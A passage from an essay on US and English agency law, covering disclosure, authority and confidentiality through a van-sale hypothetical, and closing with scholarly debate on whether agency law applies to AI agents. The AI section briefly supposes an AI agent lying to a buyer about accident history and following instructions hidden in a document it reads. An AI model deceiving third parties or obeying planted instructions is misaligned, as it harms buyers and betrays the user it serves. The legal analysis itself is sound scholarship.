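The rule that made Isabella liable for Bernard's lie applies well beyond fraud. Section 5.03 of the Restatement imputes to the principal what the agent knows, or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. In DeMott's other example, Bernard is buying land for Isabella when he discovers that Maisie has an unrecorded claim on it. He says nothing because he wants his commission. A buyer who knew about the claim would take the land subject to it, so Isabella does too.

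The "reason to know" standard prevents agents from deliberately avoiding bad news. If an estate agent sees sawdust around a building's foundations and understands that it suggests termites, the agent cannot protect the seller by declining to look further. An agent who never inspected the building has no knowledge to impute to the seller. The seller may still be liable, but only if the seller owed the buyer an inspection and had left it to the agent.

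Imputation can also bind people to terms they have never seen. In *Dye v. Tamko Building Products* (2018), which the American Law Institute summarises, roofers opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The Eleventh Circuit held that those terms, including an arbitration clause, bound the homeowners who had hired the roofers.

DeMott finds two traditional explanations for imputing an agent's knowledge to the principal incomplete. One treats principal and agent as a single person, which is a fiction. The other presumes that agents pass on what they are supposed to, but courts impute knowledge even when the agent plainly kept quiet. DeMott instead justifies imputation by its effect on incentives. Agents can often tell that the principal would rather not hear bad news, and an outsider could seldom prove that the two had such an understanding. Imputation makes that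 proof unnecessary. This argument is persuasive for principals who reward silence. It is weaker for a principal who asked all the right questions and was deceived, although that principal at least chose the agent and the third party did not.

American courts make exceptions for information that the agent must keep confidential for somebody else, such as what a lawyer has learned from another client, and for information the agent has forgotten, although some presume that an agent remembers recent information. Otherwise it generally does not matter where the agent learned the fact. English courts have given more weight to where the agent learned it. In an 1884 case, a company secretary learned of a claim on the company's shares at a will reading on the day of a relative's funeral, and the court refused to impute the knowledge because he was not there on the company's behalf.

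The most disputed exception concerns agents who turn against the principal. Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, says it covers conduct "entirely adverse" to the principal. An agent's wanting a commission is not enough. If the seller of the land had bribed Bernard to hide Maisie's claim, Isabella would not be charged with his knowledge. She would still be liable to Junius for a lie about the painting, even if Bernard was secretly working with the forger, because Junius dealt in good faith with the agent she chose. A principal also loses the exception if she learns what happened and keeps the benefit. According to DeMott, English courts define adverse conduct more broadly and do not apply this last limit.

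### Silence

People bargaining with each other generally do not have to volunteer what they know. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant heard early that the War of 1812 had ended and hurried to buy tobacco before the news raised its price. The seller asked whether there was any news that might affect the price. The US Supreme Court held that the buyer had no duty to share what he knew, but sent the case back for a jury to decide whether he had misled the seller.

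The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives a more sympathetic example: an expert who spots a Stradivarius priced at $100 in a second-hand shop may buy it without saying what it is. If experts had to disclose such discoveries, they would have less reason to look for them. That argument barely applies to a seller who hides a defect, since owners usually learn about defects by owning the thing.

Section 551 lists the situations in which a party to a business deal must disclose information. One is a relationship of trust, which Omar does not have with Dana's broker. Another is when the party has told a half-truth. If the broker tells Omar that Dana repainted a door because of a scratch but leaves out that the scratch came from a collision that bent the frame, the statement is true but misleading.

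A party must also correct a statement that has become false. In the English case *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice truthfully said in January that it brought in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time the buyer signed in May the practice had hardly any patients left. The buyer could rescind the contract because the doctor had not told him about the change.

The final exception, and the least predictable, covers facts "basic to the transaction". A party must disclose such a fact if it knows that the other party is mistaken about it and the other has good reason to expect disclosure, for example because of trade custom. A basic fact concerns what the buyer is getting, so many courts require a seller to reveal termites that a buyer could not easily find. A fact that merely affects the price may not qualify. Physically hiding something, for instance by painting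 over a crack, counts as a false statement under section 550, even if the party had no duty to speak.

Section 551 refers to parties to a transaction, and a broker is usually not one, but some courts have extended the duty to disclose to brokers. In *Lingsch v. Savage* (1963), a California appeals court held that a seller's estate agent must disclose known facts that materially affect the property's value if the buyer could not reasonably discover them. Under that rule, a client's instruction to keep quiet does not protect the broker, so a broker whose client forbids a required disclosure should refuse to go on with the sale.

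### What bargaining permits

The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in almost every American state, lets sellers praise what they sell. A specific statement of fact can become a warranty, an enforceable promise that the goods will match it, but a statement of opinion or of what the goods are worth does not. For example, a seller who says a van's engine has done 60,000 miles is stating a fact, while calling the van "a great buy" is sales talk.

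Judge Learned Hand made the same distinction in *Vulcan Metals v. Simmons* (1918). The seller of a vacuum-cleaner business had boasted about how well the machines cleaned, and had also said that nobody had yet put them on the market. Hand thought that an experienced buyer should have discounted the boasts but had no reason to discount the statement that the machines were new to the market.

A negotiator may also keep the client's lowest price secret, and normally must, because it is the client's confidential information. It is less clear whether the negotiator may lie about it. The American Bar Association's model rules prohibit lawyers from making false statements of material fact to third parties, but under the official comment, statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily do not count as statements of material fact. The reasoning is that nobody takes them literally.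 These rules govern only lawyers' professional conduct, and a court hearing a fraud claim need not follow them.

Inventing a competing offer is much riskier. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a landlord told a tenant that somebody else had offered $10,000 a year for the premises, more than twice the existing rent. The tenant agreed to match it and later alleged that the offer was made up. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed the fraud claim. A tenant expects a landlord to exaggerate the minimum acceptable rent but cannot check whether another offer exists. By the same logic, "my client told me this morning that she won't go below $17,000" is riskier than "you'll have to do better than that", because it makes a factual claim about a conversation.

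### Statements about the agent's own authority

A broker who signs for a client implies that the client has authorised the broker to do so. Section 6.10 treats this as a guarantee, called the implied warranty of authority. If the broker had no power to bind the client, the broker must compensate the third party for its losses, including the profit it expected from the deal.

Under *Collen v Wright* (1857), an agent who wrongly claims to have authority is liable for the resulting losses, even if the agent was honest and careful. Wright, a land agent, agreed to lease a farm to Collen, honestly believing that the owner had authorised the terms. The owner had not. Collen sued the owner and lost, then recovered his losses from Wright's estate, including the cost of the failed lawsuit. This rule is stricter than the law on other false statements, but an agent can usually find out what the principal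 has authorised much more easily than the other party can.

English courts have applied this rule very strictly. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors kept defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become insane, which had ended their authority. They had to pay the other side's costs. The American Law Institute's Restatement avoids that result. Under section 3.08, an agent's authority continues until the agent has notice of the client's permanent incapacity or of a court ruling on it.

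An agent is not liable under section 6.10 if the principal later ratifies the deal, if the agent made clear that it did not guarantee its authority, or if the third party knew the agent lacked authority. The agent is also not liable if it had apparent authority, because the third party can then hold the principal to the deal.

A Guam statute copied from California's Civil Code specifies the damages. According to *Breach Warranty of Authority*, the agent owes what the third party could have "recovered and collected" from the principal, plus the reasonable cost of suing the principal in good faith. If the principal is bankrupt, the agent owes little, because the third party could have collected little even from an authorised deal.

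An agent who conceals the principal can also be liable on the contract itself, whereas an agent who names the principal is normally not liable under section 6.01. Under section 6.02, agents who say they are acting for somebody but do not say whom become parties to the contract unless it provides otherwise. English courts are more lenient towards such agents. In *The Santa Carina* (1977), brokers telephoned an order for a ship's fuel to suppliers who knew that they were brokers but not whom they represented, and the Court of Appeal held that the brokers did not have to pay.

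Section 6.03 deals with an undisclosed principal, where the third party does not realise that there is a principal. The agent is a party to the contract because, as Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) points out, the third party thought they were contracting with the agent. The hidden principal is normally a party too. Rasmusen (2004) argues that this rule is efficient, though it seems odd that people can find themselves in a contract with someone they have never heard of. Rasmusen compares it with tort rules that place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

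Section 6.11 lets a third party cancel a contract if the agent falsely denied acting for anybody and the agent or principal had notice that the third party would have refused to deal with the principal. A company that sends an anonymous purchasing agent to a rival's shop may therefore stay quiet about its identity, but the agent should not answer "nobody" when the rival asks whom it represents. Riedl and Desai want developers of shopping agents to treat disclosing the principal as part of making the software honest.

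### Omar's claims

Suppose Dana has the brakes repaired after the accident and Omar then buys the van for $17,000. The van is worth only $14,500 because of the old collision. It would have been worth $18,000 if it had never been in a collision.

If the broker answered "no" when Omar asked about accidents, that was fraud. Dana's instruction not to mention the collision does not excuse the broker, and Dana is liable as well, even if she only wanted silence. The out-of-pocket measure of damages is the $17,000 price minus the van's actual value of $14,500, or $2,500. The benefit-of-the-bargain measure is the $18,000 the van would have been worth if the answer had been true, minus $14,500, or $3,500. Most American states allow the larger sum for fraud, and may add punitive damages. English courts use the out-of-pocket measure, as section 552B does for negligent misrepresentation. Omar could also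 claim related losses, such as the cost of hiring another van during repairs. If he doesn't want to keep the van, he can return it to Dana and ask for his $17,000 back.

The broker could instead refuse to answer, saying, "I can't discuss the van's history, so have a mechanic look at it." This follows Dana's instruction without deceiving Omar, and Omar would normally have no claim. But the broker could not stay silent about a bent frame that made the van unsafe and that an ordinary inspection would miss, at least in states that take a broad view of basic facts. The same goes for the brakes if nobody had repaired them, because a buyer assumes that a van on sale for immediate use can stop.

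The broker may keep Dana's $15,500 figure from Omar, who has no claim for not being told. If the broker said that Dana would never go below $17,000, Omar would probably still lose, because most courts would regard this as ordinary bargaining. He would also have difficulty proving a loss if the van was worth what he paid. At most, he could plausibly claim the $1,500 difference between the two figures, and only if he showed that Dana would have sold to him at $15,500. If the broker invented a rival bid of $16,900, Omar would have a much better case.

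Whether Dana has to honour the warranty depends on what the broker promised and what Dana's conduct led Omar to expect. Describing the van is a normal part of selling it, so a statement that the gearbox was new would bind her. A promise to pay for all repairs for a year is more unusual, but two English cases about horse sales help to show when it would bind her. In *Brady v Todd* (1861), a private owner's servant had authority to sell a horse but not to guarantee it, so the owner was not bound. In *Howard v Sheward* (1866), the seller was a horse dealer, and the guarantee bound him even though he had forbidden it, because dealers' staff commonly gave guarantees. Dana is therefore probably not bound by the repair promise if she is a private seller, but probably is if she runs a van dealership and the broker works there.

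Suppose the gearbox fails after two months and the repair costs $2,800. If the warranty binds Dana, Omar can claim the $2,800 from her, and she can seek it from the broker for exceeding instructions. If it does not, Omar can claim the $2,800 from the broker under section 6.10, plus the reasonable cost of any good-faith attempt to enforce the warranty against Dana. He would get nothing if he had known that the broker had no authority to give the warranty, for example because Dana's advertisement offered the van "as is, no warranty". If the broker had referred only to "my client" without naming Dana, Omar may not need section 6.10, because the broker would be a party to the contract and directly liable on the warranty.

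## Legal doctrine on confidential information

The broker must keep Dana's minimum price from Omar. Lee's offer is a harder case because Lee, a possible buyer, asked the broker to keep it confidential, while Dana hired the broker partly to find out what buyers would pay.

### Keeping the principal's secrets

Under section 8.05 of the Restatement, agents may not use or communicate the principal's confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's. The duty depends on purpose because a broker could hardly sell a van without repeating some of what its owner has said about it. The broker may tell Omar the mileage because that serves Dana's purposes, but may not tell him about the $15,500 as a favour or to earn a quick commission.

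The older rule, section 395 of the 1958 Restatement, prohibited agents from using such information to compete with or injure the principal, unless it was general knowledge. Section 8.05 does not mention injury, so an agent who profits from a client's secret can breach the section even if the client loses nothing. The duty also covers information unrelated to the agent's task. Saylor Academy quotes a passage on section 395 about agents who secretly read an employer's papers. Similarly, a broker who sees a delivery contract on Dana's desk while photographing the van may not pass its terms to her competitors.

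The duty of confidentiality continues after the agency ends. DeMott contrasts it with the duty not to compete, which normally ends with the relationship. A former agent can therefore open a rival business but cannot take the old employer's customer list there. The 1958 Restatement did let former agents use their general knowledge of the trade and any customers' names they remembered. This is a sensible concession to people who need to earn a living, but it makes the result depend partly on how much the agent remembers.

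The duty also applies to people the agent brings in to help. DeMott describes *Veleron Holding v. Morgan Stanley* (2015), in which a shareholder borrowed money to buy shares and pledged them as security. The lender appointed Morgan Stanley to sell the shares if the shareholder defaulted. The shareholder alleged that Morgan Stanley learned the lender was about to demand money the shareholder did not have, and then bet on the share price falling. Morgan Stanley had never signed a confidentiality agreement. The court called this a "woeful omission" but held that it made no difference, because the lender's duty of confidentiality to the shareholder could bind Morgan Stanley as the lender's subagent.

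### When an agent may disclose

The official comments on sections 395 and 8.05 allow an agent to reveal confidential information to protect a superior interest of the agent or of a third party. An agent may tell the police that the principal is committing a crime or is about to. The comment on section 8.05 also allows the agent to tell a private person who is being harmed by the principal's illegal conduct.

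The Tenth Circuit's *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* (1972) shows that an agent can avoid liability for disclosing confidential information even when the principal has done nothing deliberately wrong. The holders of an Oklahoma oil and gas lease hired Sperry-Sun to survey their well, under a contract that prohibited it from disclosing the results to any third party. The survey showed that the well was not vertical. Below about 6,800 feet it ran under a neighbouring tract, and it was producing oil and gas that belonged to other people. Sperry-Sun's employees told those people, who sued the leaseholders and won the proceeds. The leaseholders then sued Sperry-Sun for breaking its promise of secrecy, and lost.

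The court accepted that the contract was proper when the parties signed it, but enforcing it after the survey would have helped the leaseholders take oil and gas they did not own. Although the trespass was accidental, it could have become a crime if they had kept pumping after learning of it. The court was also concerned that others in Sperry-Sun's position would have to either break a contract and hope somebody later proved a crime, or keep quiet about a possible crime.

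Sperry-Sun was a contractor relying on public policy, but the court drew on an agency case, *Willig v. Gold* (1946). Gold had found a buyer for Willig's business and was unhappy with his commission. He told Willig's insurer that Willig had been underpaying his premiums, and the insurer gave him a share of the money it recovered. A California court rejected Willig's claim against Gold, saying it was sure that no case required an agent to hide a principal's dishonesty from its victim. The decision protects the victim, but it also lets an agent with a grievance make money from a client's secrets.

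Congress has created a narrower protection for people who report suspected violations of law. Under 18 U.S.C. section 1833(b), as set out in Justia's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, an individual is not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, provided the disclosure is solely for reporting or investigating a suspected violation. Gold might have struggled to meet that condition. According to the text on govinfo, the immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal, and employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements with employees.

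Employees need only suspect that the law was broken, so they do not have to predict whether a judge will agree. But the statute does not cover telling the victim or a newspaper, so it would not have helped Sperry-Sun. It also gives immunity only from trade secret claims, so an employee who reveals other confidential information needs other protection.

### When an agent must disclose

An agent who is permitted to disclose confidential information can also choose not to. Nothing in *Lachman* suggests that Sperry-Sun would have owed the neighbours damages if it had kept quiet, since there is no general duty to rescue strangers.

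The best-known exception comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then ordered staff to take no further action to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her.

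The court held that Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists for failing to protect her, although she had never been their patient. A special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim can create a duty to act, and the therapists had such a relationship with Poddar because they were treating him. They had to take reasonable care to protect Tarasoff, which might mean warning her, telling the police or taking other steps, depending on the circumstances. The police had no such relationship with Poddar and owed her no duty.

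In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, professional associations objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only use the skill normal in their profession, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. Justice Mosk, writing separately, would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence. Justice Clark dissented, arguing that a duty to warn would greatly impair treatment, which needs confidentiality to be effective. This is a serious objection to a general rule, but it is less persuasive on the facts of the case because the psychologist had already told the police.

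California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985 to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt it in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999). The psychiatrist in that case had not warned anyone that a patient wanted to kill his stepfather, and the patient later killed him. A Texas statute allowed the psychiatrist to tell the police but did not require it.

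Courts can also order people to disclose what they know. In *People v. Keating* (1955), the lawyer for a private anti-crime committee had publicly alleged illegal wiretapping and police corruption. He refused to name his informers to a grand jury because they had spoken to him in confidence. The New York Appellate Division upheld his five-day jail sentence. New York gave a right of silence to a few relationships, such as lawyer and client, but not to investigator and informer. An agent who promises absolute secrecy therefore usually promises more than the law allows.

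### Secrets that an outsider entrusts to the agent

Keating's informers were not his principals, but they had still trusted him with information. Someone in their position can sometimes sue for breach of confidence. The usual English test comes from *Coco v AN Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), in which an inventor had shown his moped engine to a manufacturer before their talks collapsed. The claimant must show that:

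- the information was confidential in nature and not already public;
- the recipient received it in circumstances that would have told a reasonable person it was confidential;
- the recipient used or disclosed it without permission, normally to the claimant's detriment.

The inventor could not get an injunction, because he had too little evidence that the manufacturer had used anything confidential.

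American courts apply a similar tort less consistently and often rely on contract instead. In *Faris v. Enberg* (1979), a man gave a sports broadcaster his written idea for a quiz show, and the broadcaster later hosted a similar programme. A California appeals court rejected the man's claim because he had never indicated that he was sharing the idea in confidence. A person who wants secrecy should therefore ask for it before sharing the information, when the recipient can still refuse.

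Trade secret law protects only some confidential information. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which almost every state has adopted, the information must be valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot easily find it out, and its owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Misuse includes acquiring the secret improperly, for example by theft, and using or disclosing it without consent despite having reason to know that it came with a duty of secrecy. An agent who receives a supplier's unpublished formula under a confidentiality agreement can commit this wrong even if only the principal benefits.

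An agent who accepts an outsider's secret may have a duty to tell the principal. In *Hustad v. Drives*, a Wisconsin court said that agents must tell the principal every material fact about the business entrusted to them, or pay for any loss their silence causes. Section 8.11 requires only a reasonable effort to pass on such facts, and the principal can say that she does not want them. The duty also does not apply if telling the principal would violate a superior duty that the agent owes to someone else.

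Deciding which duties are superior can be difficult. A lawyer's duty to another client clearly is superior, but a broker's casual promise to a buyer normally should not be. If it were, an agent could defeat the principal's right to information just by promising the other side to keep quiet. The outsider also usually knows whom the agent represents, and so has little reason to expect the agent to hide things from the principal.

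When the agent does have a superior duty, section 5.03 does not impute the agent's knowledge to the principal either. The usual presumption that agents pass on what they know makes no sense when the agent ought to stay silent, as Chest of Books' *Of Notice To An Agent Part 2* points out. The exception is also fair to the principal, who would otherwise be held responsible for knowing a fact she had no right to hear. DeMott cites a North Carolina case in which the court refused to treat an employer as knowing what employees had told the company doctor in confidence.

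The exception can hurt outsiders. If Bernard had learned of Maisie's claim on the land as a lawyer for an earlier client, and still owed that client a duty of confidentiality, his knowledge would not count against Isabella. Maisie might then lose her claim because of a duty Bernard owed to someone else, though she could have protected herself by recording the claim.

### Agents with several principals

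Conflicts over information are most common when an agent serves several principals. In *Kelly v Cooper* (1992), a firm of estate agents in Bermuda was selling two neighbouring houses for different owners. The businessman Ross Perot agreed to buy one and then made an offer for the other. The agents did not tell the second owner about the first deal, although a buyer who wants both houses may pay more for the second. The Privy Council held that the agents had not breached their duty. Sellers know that estate agents act for many clients, so the owner had implicitly agreed that the agents could keep other clients' information confidential.

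The House of Lords was stricter in *Hilton v Barker Booth and Eastwood* (2005). A law firm represented both sides of a property deal and did not tell one client, a builder, that the other had been to prison for fraud. The firm argued that it owed the other client confidentiality, but it still had to compensate the builder because it had chosen to take on duties that it could not perform together. The two decisions are compatible if they depend on what the client could reasonably expect. Clients expect an estate agent to have other clients, but they do not expect a solicitor they hire for a deal to conceal something important about the other party.

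An agent can often avoid the conflict by getting consent. Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's text requires an agent who acts for both sides to tell each principal about the other. The agent must also disclose any other facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows them or does not want to know them. The agent may be unable to do this if the fact that would make one principal refuse is the other's secret. The agent then needs the other principal's permission to reveal it, and otherwise should not take the second job.

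A firm can also separate the information by assigning different staff to each client and preventing them from sharing files, though a broker who works alone cannot do this. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), the accounting firm KPMG had learned about Prince Jefri of Brunei's finances while helping him with a lawsuit, and then agreed to investigate related matters for the country's investment agency. KPMG set up a barrier between the two teams. The House of Lords still stopped the work, because the barrier had been created for the occasion between people used to working together and did not remove the risk of a leak.

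The remaining option is to withdraw. Under section 3.10, an agent can end the agency at any time by telling the principal, although doing so may break a contract between them. DeMott explains that stopping work without notice is a breach of loyalty, because the principal may miss a deadline while believing that the agent is handling it. Withdrawal does not release the agent from confidentiality, so the agent may have to leave without saying why.

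### Lee's offer and the worn brakes

Suppose Lee offers $16,400 for the van before Omar agrees to buy it, and asks the broker to keep the offer confidential.

The broker may, and must, tell Dana about the offer. Lee made it so that Dana could accept it, and she cannot accept it without hearing it. Lee's request is most naturally read as asking the broker to keep the figure from other buyers.

It would be different if Lee added, "I could go up to $17,200, but don't tell Dana." Dana would want to know that, so the broker should interrupt and explain that anything Lee says about the sale will go to Dana. A broker who instead promises secrecy has probably not acquired a superior duty to Lee under section 8.11, and must still tell Dana. Lee might then have a claim for the broken promise. If Lee were an existing client who had disclosed the $17,200 limit while getting advice on a loan, the broker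 would have a much better reason to keep it from Dana. But the broker could not then bargain against Lee for Dana without consent from both, and would normally have to withdraw from the sale.

Lee asked for confidentiality, so a broker who accepted the offer on those terms may not tell Omar about the $16,400. The broker also may not use the figure indirectly, for example by telling Omar that he must beat $16,400 without saying why. If Omar asks whether anyone else has bid, the broker can decline to answer but cannot lie. If Lee had not asked for confidentiality, Dana could have let the broker quote the offer to Omar, since sellers often use one bid to raise another.

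If the broker reveals the figure anyway and Omar outbids Lee, Lee's best claim is for breach of confidence or breach of the promise. A trade secret claim is less likely to succeed. An older Restatement of Torts excluded the amount of a secret bid from trade secrets because it concerned a single event. The modern statute has no such exclusion, but Lee would still have to show that the figure had commercial value as a secret. Dana would be liable too if she told the broker to reveal the offer.

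Lee would also have to prove a loss. Because of the collision, the van is worth only $14,500 even with new brakes, so if Dana would have accepted $16,400, losing it saved Lee $1,900. If the van were worth $18,000, Lee would have lost a bargain worth $1,600. As it is, Lee might recover some wasted expenses, but probably little else.

Suppose Dana tells the broker not to mention the brakes to anyone who test-drives the van. The broker may warn drivers anyway, because their safety is a superior interest. Dana's instruction is probably unlawful, in which case the broker doesn't have to obey it. The National Association of Realtors' *Risk Management & License Law Forum* advises estate agents that complying with an instruction they know to be unlawful could breach their duty of loyalty. That makes sense here too, since silence would expose Dana to a claim from anyone the van injured.

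If the broker hands over the keys, the broker must at least give a warning, and this duty does not depend on a special relationship like the one in *Tarasoff*. A warning may not be enough, because Omar might accept the risk and drive off, and the pedestrian cannot choose whether to accept that risk.

A broker who only advertises the van may still warn drivers but probably has no duty to. Withdrawing from the sale would end the broker's involvement but would not protect the next person to drive the van.

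This permission does not cover Dana's $15,500 figure, which endangers nobody. If the van is safe to drive, the old collision affects only its price, so the broker should keep the collision confidential as long as the law allows Dana to stay silent about it. If Dana told Omar that the van had never been in an accident, she would be defrauding him, and under the reasoning in *Willig* the broker could tell him the truth.

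## Can these rules apply to software? The scholarly arguments

Now suppose Dana sells the van through an AI agent. It reads her documents, answers buyers' messages and uses an app to unlock the van for test drives. If it falsely tells Omar that the van has never been in an accident and he buys it, he loses as much as he would have lost to a lying broker, but he has no broker to sue. Whether he can sue Dana, and for what, depends on whether the rules about one person acting for another also cover a program.

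Kolt reports an apparent consensus that software cannot be a legal agent under current common law. Scholars disagree much more about whether the law should change and how courts should handle harm from AI agents if it doesn't.

### Software as a tool

Under a comment on section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and "at present" programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An instrumentality is a tool whose effects count as the acts of the person using it, so if a shop's card machine charges a customer twice, the shop is treated as having done so itself.

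The comment has weaker support than its wording suggests. Kolt notes that the comment's phrase "at present" leaves room for a different rule as technology changes, and that the drafters cited only one supporting article and omitted earlier scholars who disagreed. One of those scholars argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent whenever a principal uses it like one. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt also quotes, points out that agency law has always dealt with agents who use their own discretion and sometimes do the opposite of what the principal wanted. If so, the unpredictability of AI agents is a reason to apply agency law to them.

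DeMott returned to the question in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). According to Mik's review, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott still regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and as the legal agent of neither. Only a person can be an agent, and a program does not become a person by becoming more capable. Mik adds that an agent must have assets of its own, because it can be liable for losses. That goes slightly too far, since a penniless human can be an agent, but a court must be able to order the agent to pay.

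DeMott would still borrow one doctrine from agency law, apparent authority, which could supply "anchor points for liability" when a firm presents a tool to outsiders as able to deal on its behalf. Outsiders cannot see what instructions the firm gave the software or tell whether it is working properly, so the firm should not escape a deal by proving that the software departed from them. Learned Hand reasoned in much the same way about the singer who dealt with Edison's employee.

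Mik replies that if the software is a tool, its user is already responsible for what it does, so apparent authority may be redundant. Mik also argues that apparent authority depends on a third party's belief that one entity has power to act for another, and that many people dealing with software will not perceive two entities. Mik doubts that an Amazon customer would distinguish between Amazon and its shopping bot. If the software works in the background, or if two AI agents deal with each other, perhaps nobody has formed a belief about authority.

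The second reply is convincing for a bot on a company's own website but less so for a personal assistant. If Omar gets a message signed "Dana's AI assistant", he can easily think of Dana and the assistant separately. The first reply leaves open how much Dana is responsible for. Suppose the AI agent promises Omar free repairs for a year. If its messages are Dana's messages, she has made that promise. The same promise from a human broker probably would not bind a private seller like her. Contract law does stop buyers from enforcing offers that they should have recognised as mistakes, so Omar could not demand the van for $1. But an offer of free repairs is unusual without being an obvious mistake, and apparent authority is a more useful way to limit Dana's responsibility for it.

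Omar would be worse off if courts called the software a legal agent and changed nothing else. Simon Chesterman, in a passage that Kolt quotes, warns that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law would offer no remedy when software did something nobody asked for. This overstates the position in tort, where employers are often liable for employees who ignored instructions, but contract law does have this gap. A human broker who promises more than the principal authorized must compensate the buyer under section 6.10. Software cannot pay, so Omar would have no claim against anyone on the promise.

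### Problems to solve rather than rules to apply

Kolt avoids the question of status by using agency law as a guide to what can go wrong, as do Desai and Riedl. Kolt calls it an "analytic lens" and uses it to study four problems: agents know things their principals don't, need discretion, may be disloyal, and may delegate work to others. Desai and Riedl treat the law as a specification for engineers, with harms to avoid and goals to meet. None of them proposes that courts apply the Restatement directly to a program.

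They disagree about the solutions. Kolt doubts the usual ones will work. A principal can motivate a human agent with a commission, monitor the agent's work and sue if things go wrong. Commissions and lawsuits may have no effect on software, and people may be unable to supervise a program that acts very fast and in unexpected ways. Kolt therefore wants new liability rules, more visibility into how firms build and use AI agents, and "inclusivity", meaning that AI agents should serve broader social interests as well as those of their users.

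Desai and Riedl reply that Kolt explains that AI agents are not human, then looks for human remedies. Engineers can monitor software more closely than an employer can monitor a person. AI agents also often reach other businesses through APIs, which let one program send requests to another. One critic of AI agents has imagined a mistaken order for a thousand pizzas, but a pizzeria can program its ordering system to refuse one. Desai and Riedl also complain that Kolt's three principles are too general to build from.

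Desai and Riedl have the better argument about purchases, where the seller's system can check each order. Their argument is weaker for false statements, because no interface will reject a well-formed message such as "No, it has never been in an accident," even when it is false. Inclusivity could require more than agency law does. A broker who had to serve Omar's interests as well as Dana's would have to tell him that Dana will accept $15,500.

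Neither approach includes guidance for a judge once Omar has sued. Desai and Riedl firmly oppose describing software in human terms. They think it could lead to legal personhood for software, and that firms could then use the software to avoid liability.

### Divided control and missing self-interest

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the analogy is misleading. Agency law assumes that one principal controls one agent, but several parties shape what an AI agent does: the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built an application around it, and the user. The user cannot see or change most of what the others have done.

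An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, shows how the roles vary from case to case. A customer who tells an airline's AI agent to book a cheap flight is a third party, because the software belongs to the airline. A novelist whose literary agency uses AI to pitch books to publishers has a legal agent, but that agent is the agency, not the software. Someone who uses a coding tool to update their own blog has no legal agent.

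The software also cannot be the literary agency's subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the job. A subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of the appointing agent's. The software meets neither requirement because it has no assets and its developer's instructions override the novelist's.

The other difference is self-interest. Human agents are tempted to put themselves first, and the law deters them by threatening their money and reputation. An AI agent has neither, so the threat doesn't work on it. It can still end up serving the wrong person if it follows an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a document it reads. Unlike a broker who takes a bribe, the AI agent would not have decided to betray its user.

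These arguments are stronger against relying on an AI agent's loyalty than against giving outsiders a claim. As Cheong and colleagues acknowledge, many human agency relationships also involve chains of companies and staff, and courts deal with them one relationship at a time. The literary agency can be the legal agent and the software its tool. Deterring the employee is only a small part of what respondeat superior does, since employees often cannot pay. The doctrine makes the employer pay, and the employer can change how the work is done. A firm that pays for its AI agent's mistakes has a reason to reduce them, whether or not the software can respond to incentives.

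That still requires someone to identify the firm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical standards can show that an AI agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a register that ties each AI system to an identified legal person. The register would help a pedestrian find a defendant, but it would not settle whether that defendant had done anything wrong.

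*Acting with AI* (2026) would vary the legal test according to how the user and the system interacted. Product liability law would apply where the user treated the system purely as a tool. Where they planned the task together, courts would use the control test for independent contractors. A third category covers systems that drift from what the user wanted. The categories are sensible, but one sale could involve all three, and the pedestrian would have to reconstruct Dana's conversations with her software to find out which applied.

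### The missing tort

It may seem that courts could simply treat the AI agent as Dana's employee and make her pay under section 7.07. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, explains why that does not work:

1. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort.
2. To commit a tort, the employee must have breached a legal duty.
3. The law imposes duties on persons, and software is not a person.
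4. Software therefore cannot commit a tort, and the employer has nothing to be vicariously liable for.

O'Keefe compares telling an AI system to follow the law with telling a cow to do so. Section 7.07 also requires an employee to be a legal agent, which software is not. Giving software legal duties would make it capable of committing a tort, but would not make it an employee.

One way around this is to set aside the AI agent's tort and attribute its act directly to Dana. This follows from treating the software as a tool, and it works well if she told the AI agent to lie or knew that the brakes were worn, but badly if she was careful. Suppose a garage emails a report on the brakes. The AI agent opens the report, files it, and unlocks the van for Omar an hour later, and Dana never sees the report. An employee who did this would have been negligent, and Dana would be liable.

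With the AI agent, a court can say that Dana unlocked the van, but that alone does not show she was at fault. Similarly, a driver who hits somebody because well-maintained brakes suddenly fail is not necessarily negligent. The pedestrian would have to show that Dana was careless in relying on the software, or that the software was defective. California's rule on brakes might not help the pedestrian, because *Maloney* involved a negligent human mechanic.

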